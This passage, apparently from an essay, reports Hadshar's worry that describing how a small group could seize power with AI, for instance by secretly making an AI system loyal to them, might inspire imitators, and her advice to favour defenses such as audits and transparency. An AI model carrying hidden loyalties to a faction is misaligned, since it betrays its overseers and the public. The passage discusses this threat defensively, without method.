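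Publicity could also make matters worse. Hadshar warns that describing how a small group could seize power may give ambitious people ideas, or persuade them to strike first because they expect others to. This fear seems exaggerated for conventional coups, which have become less common since Edward Luttwak's *Coup d'État: A Practical Handbook* appeared in 1968. But coup plotters already knew to use tanks and seize radio stations, whereas few people have thought of secretly making an AI system loyal to them or building an artificial hell.

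For this reason, Hadshar advises most people to keep the danger in mind rather than work on it directly. She recommends that those who do work on it focus more on defenses such as audits and transparency, which are of little use to a would-be tyrant, than on detailed accounts of how to take over.
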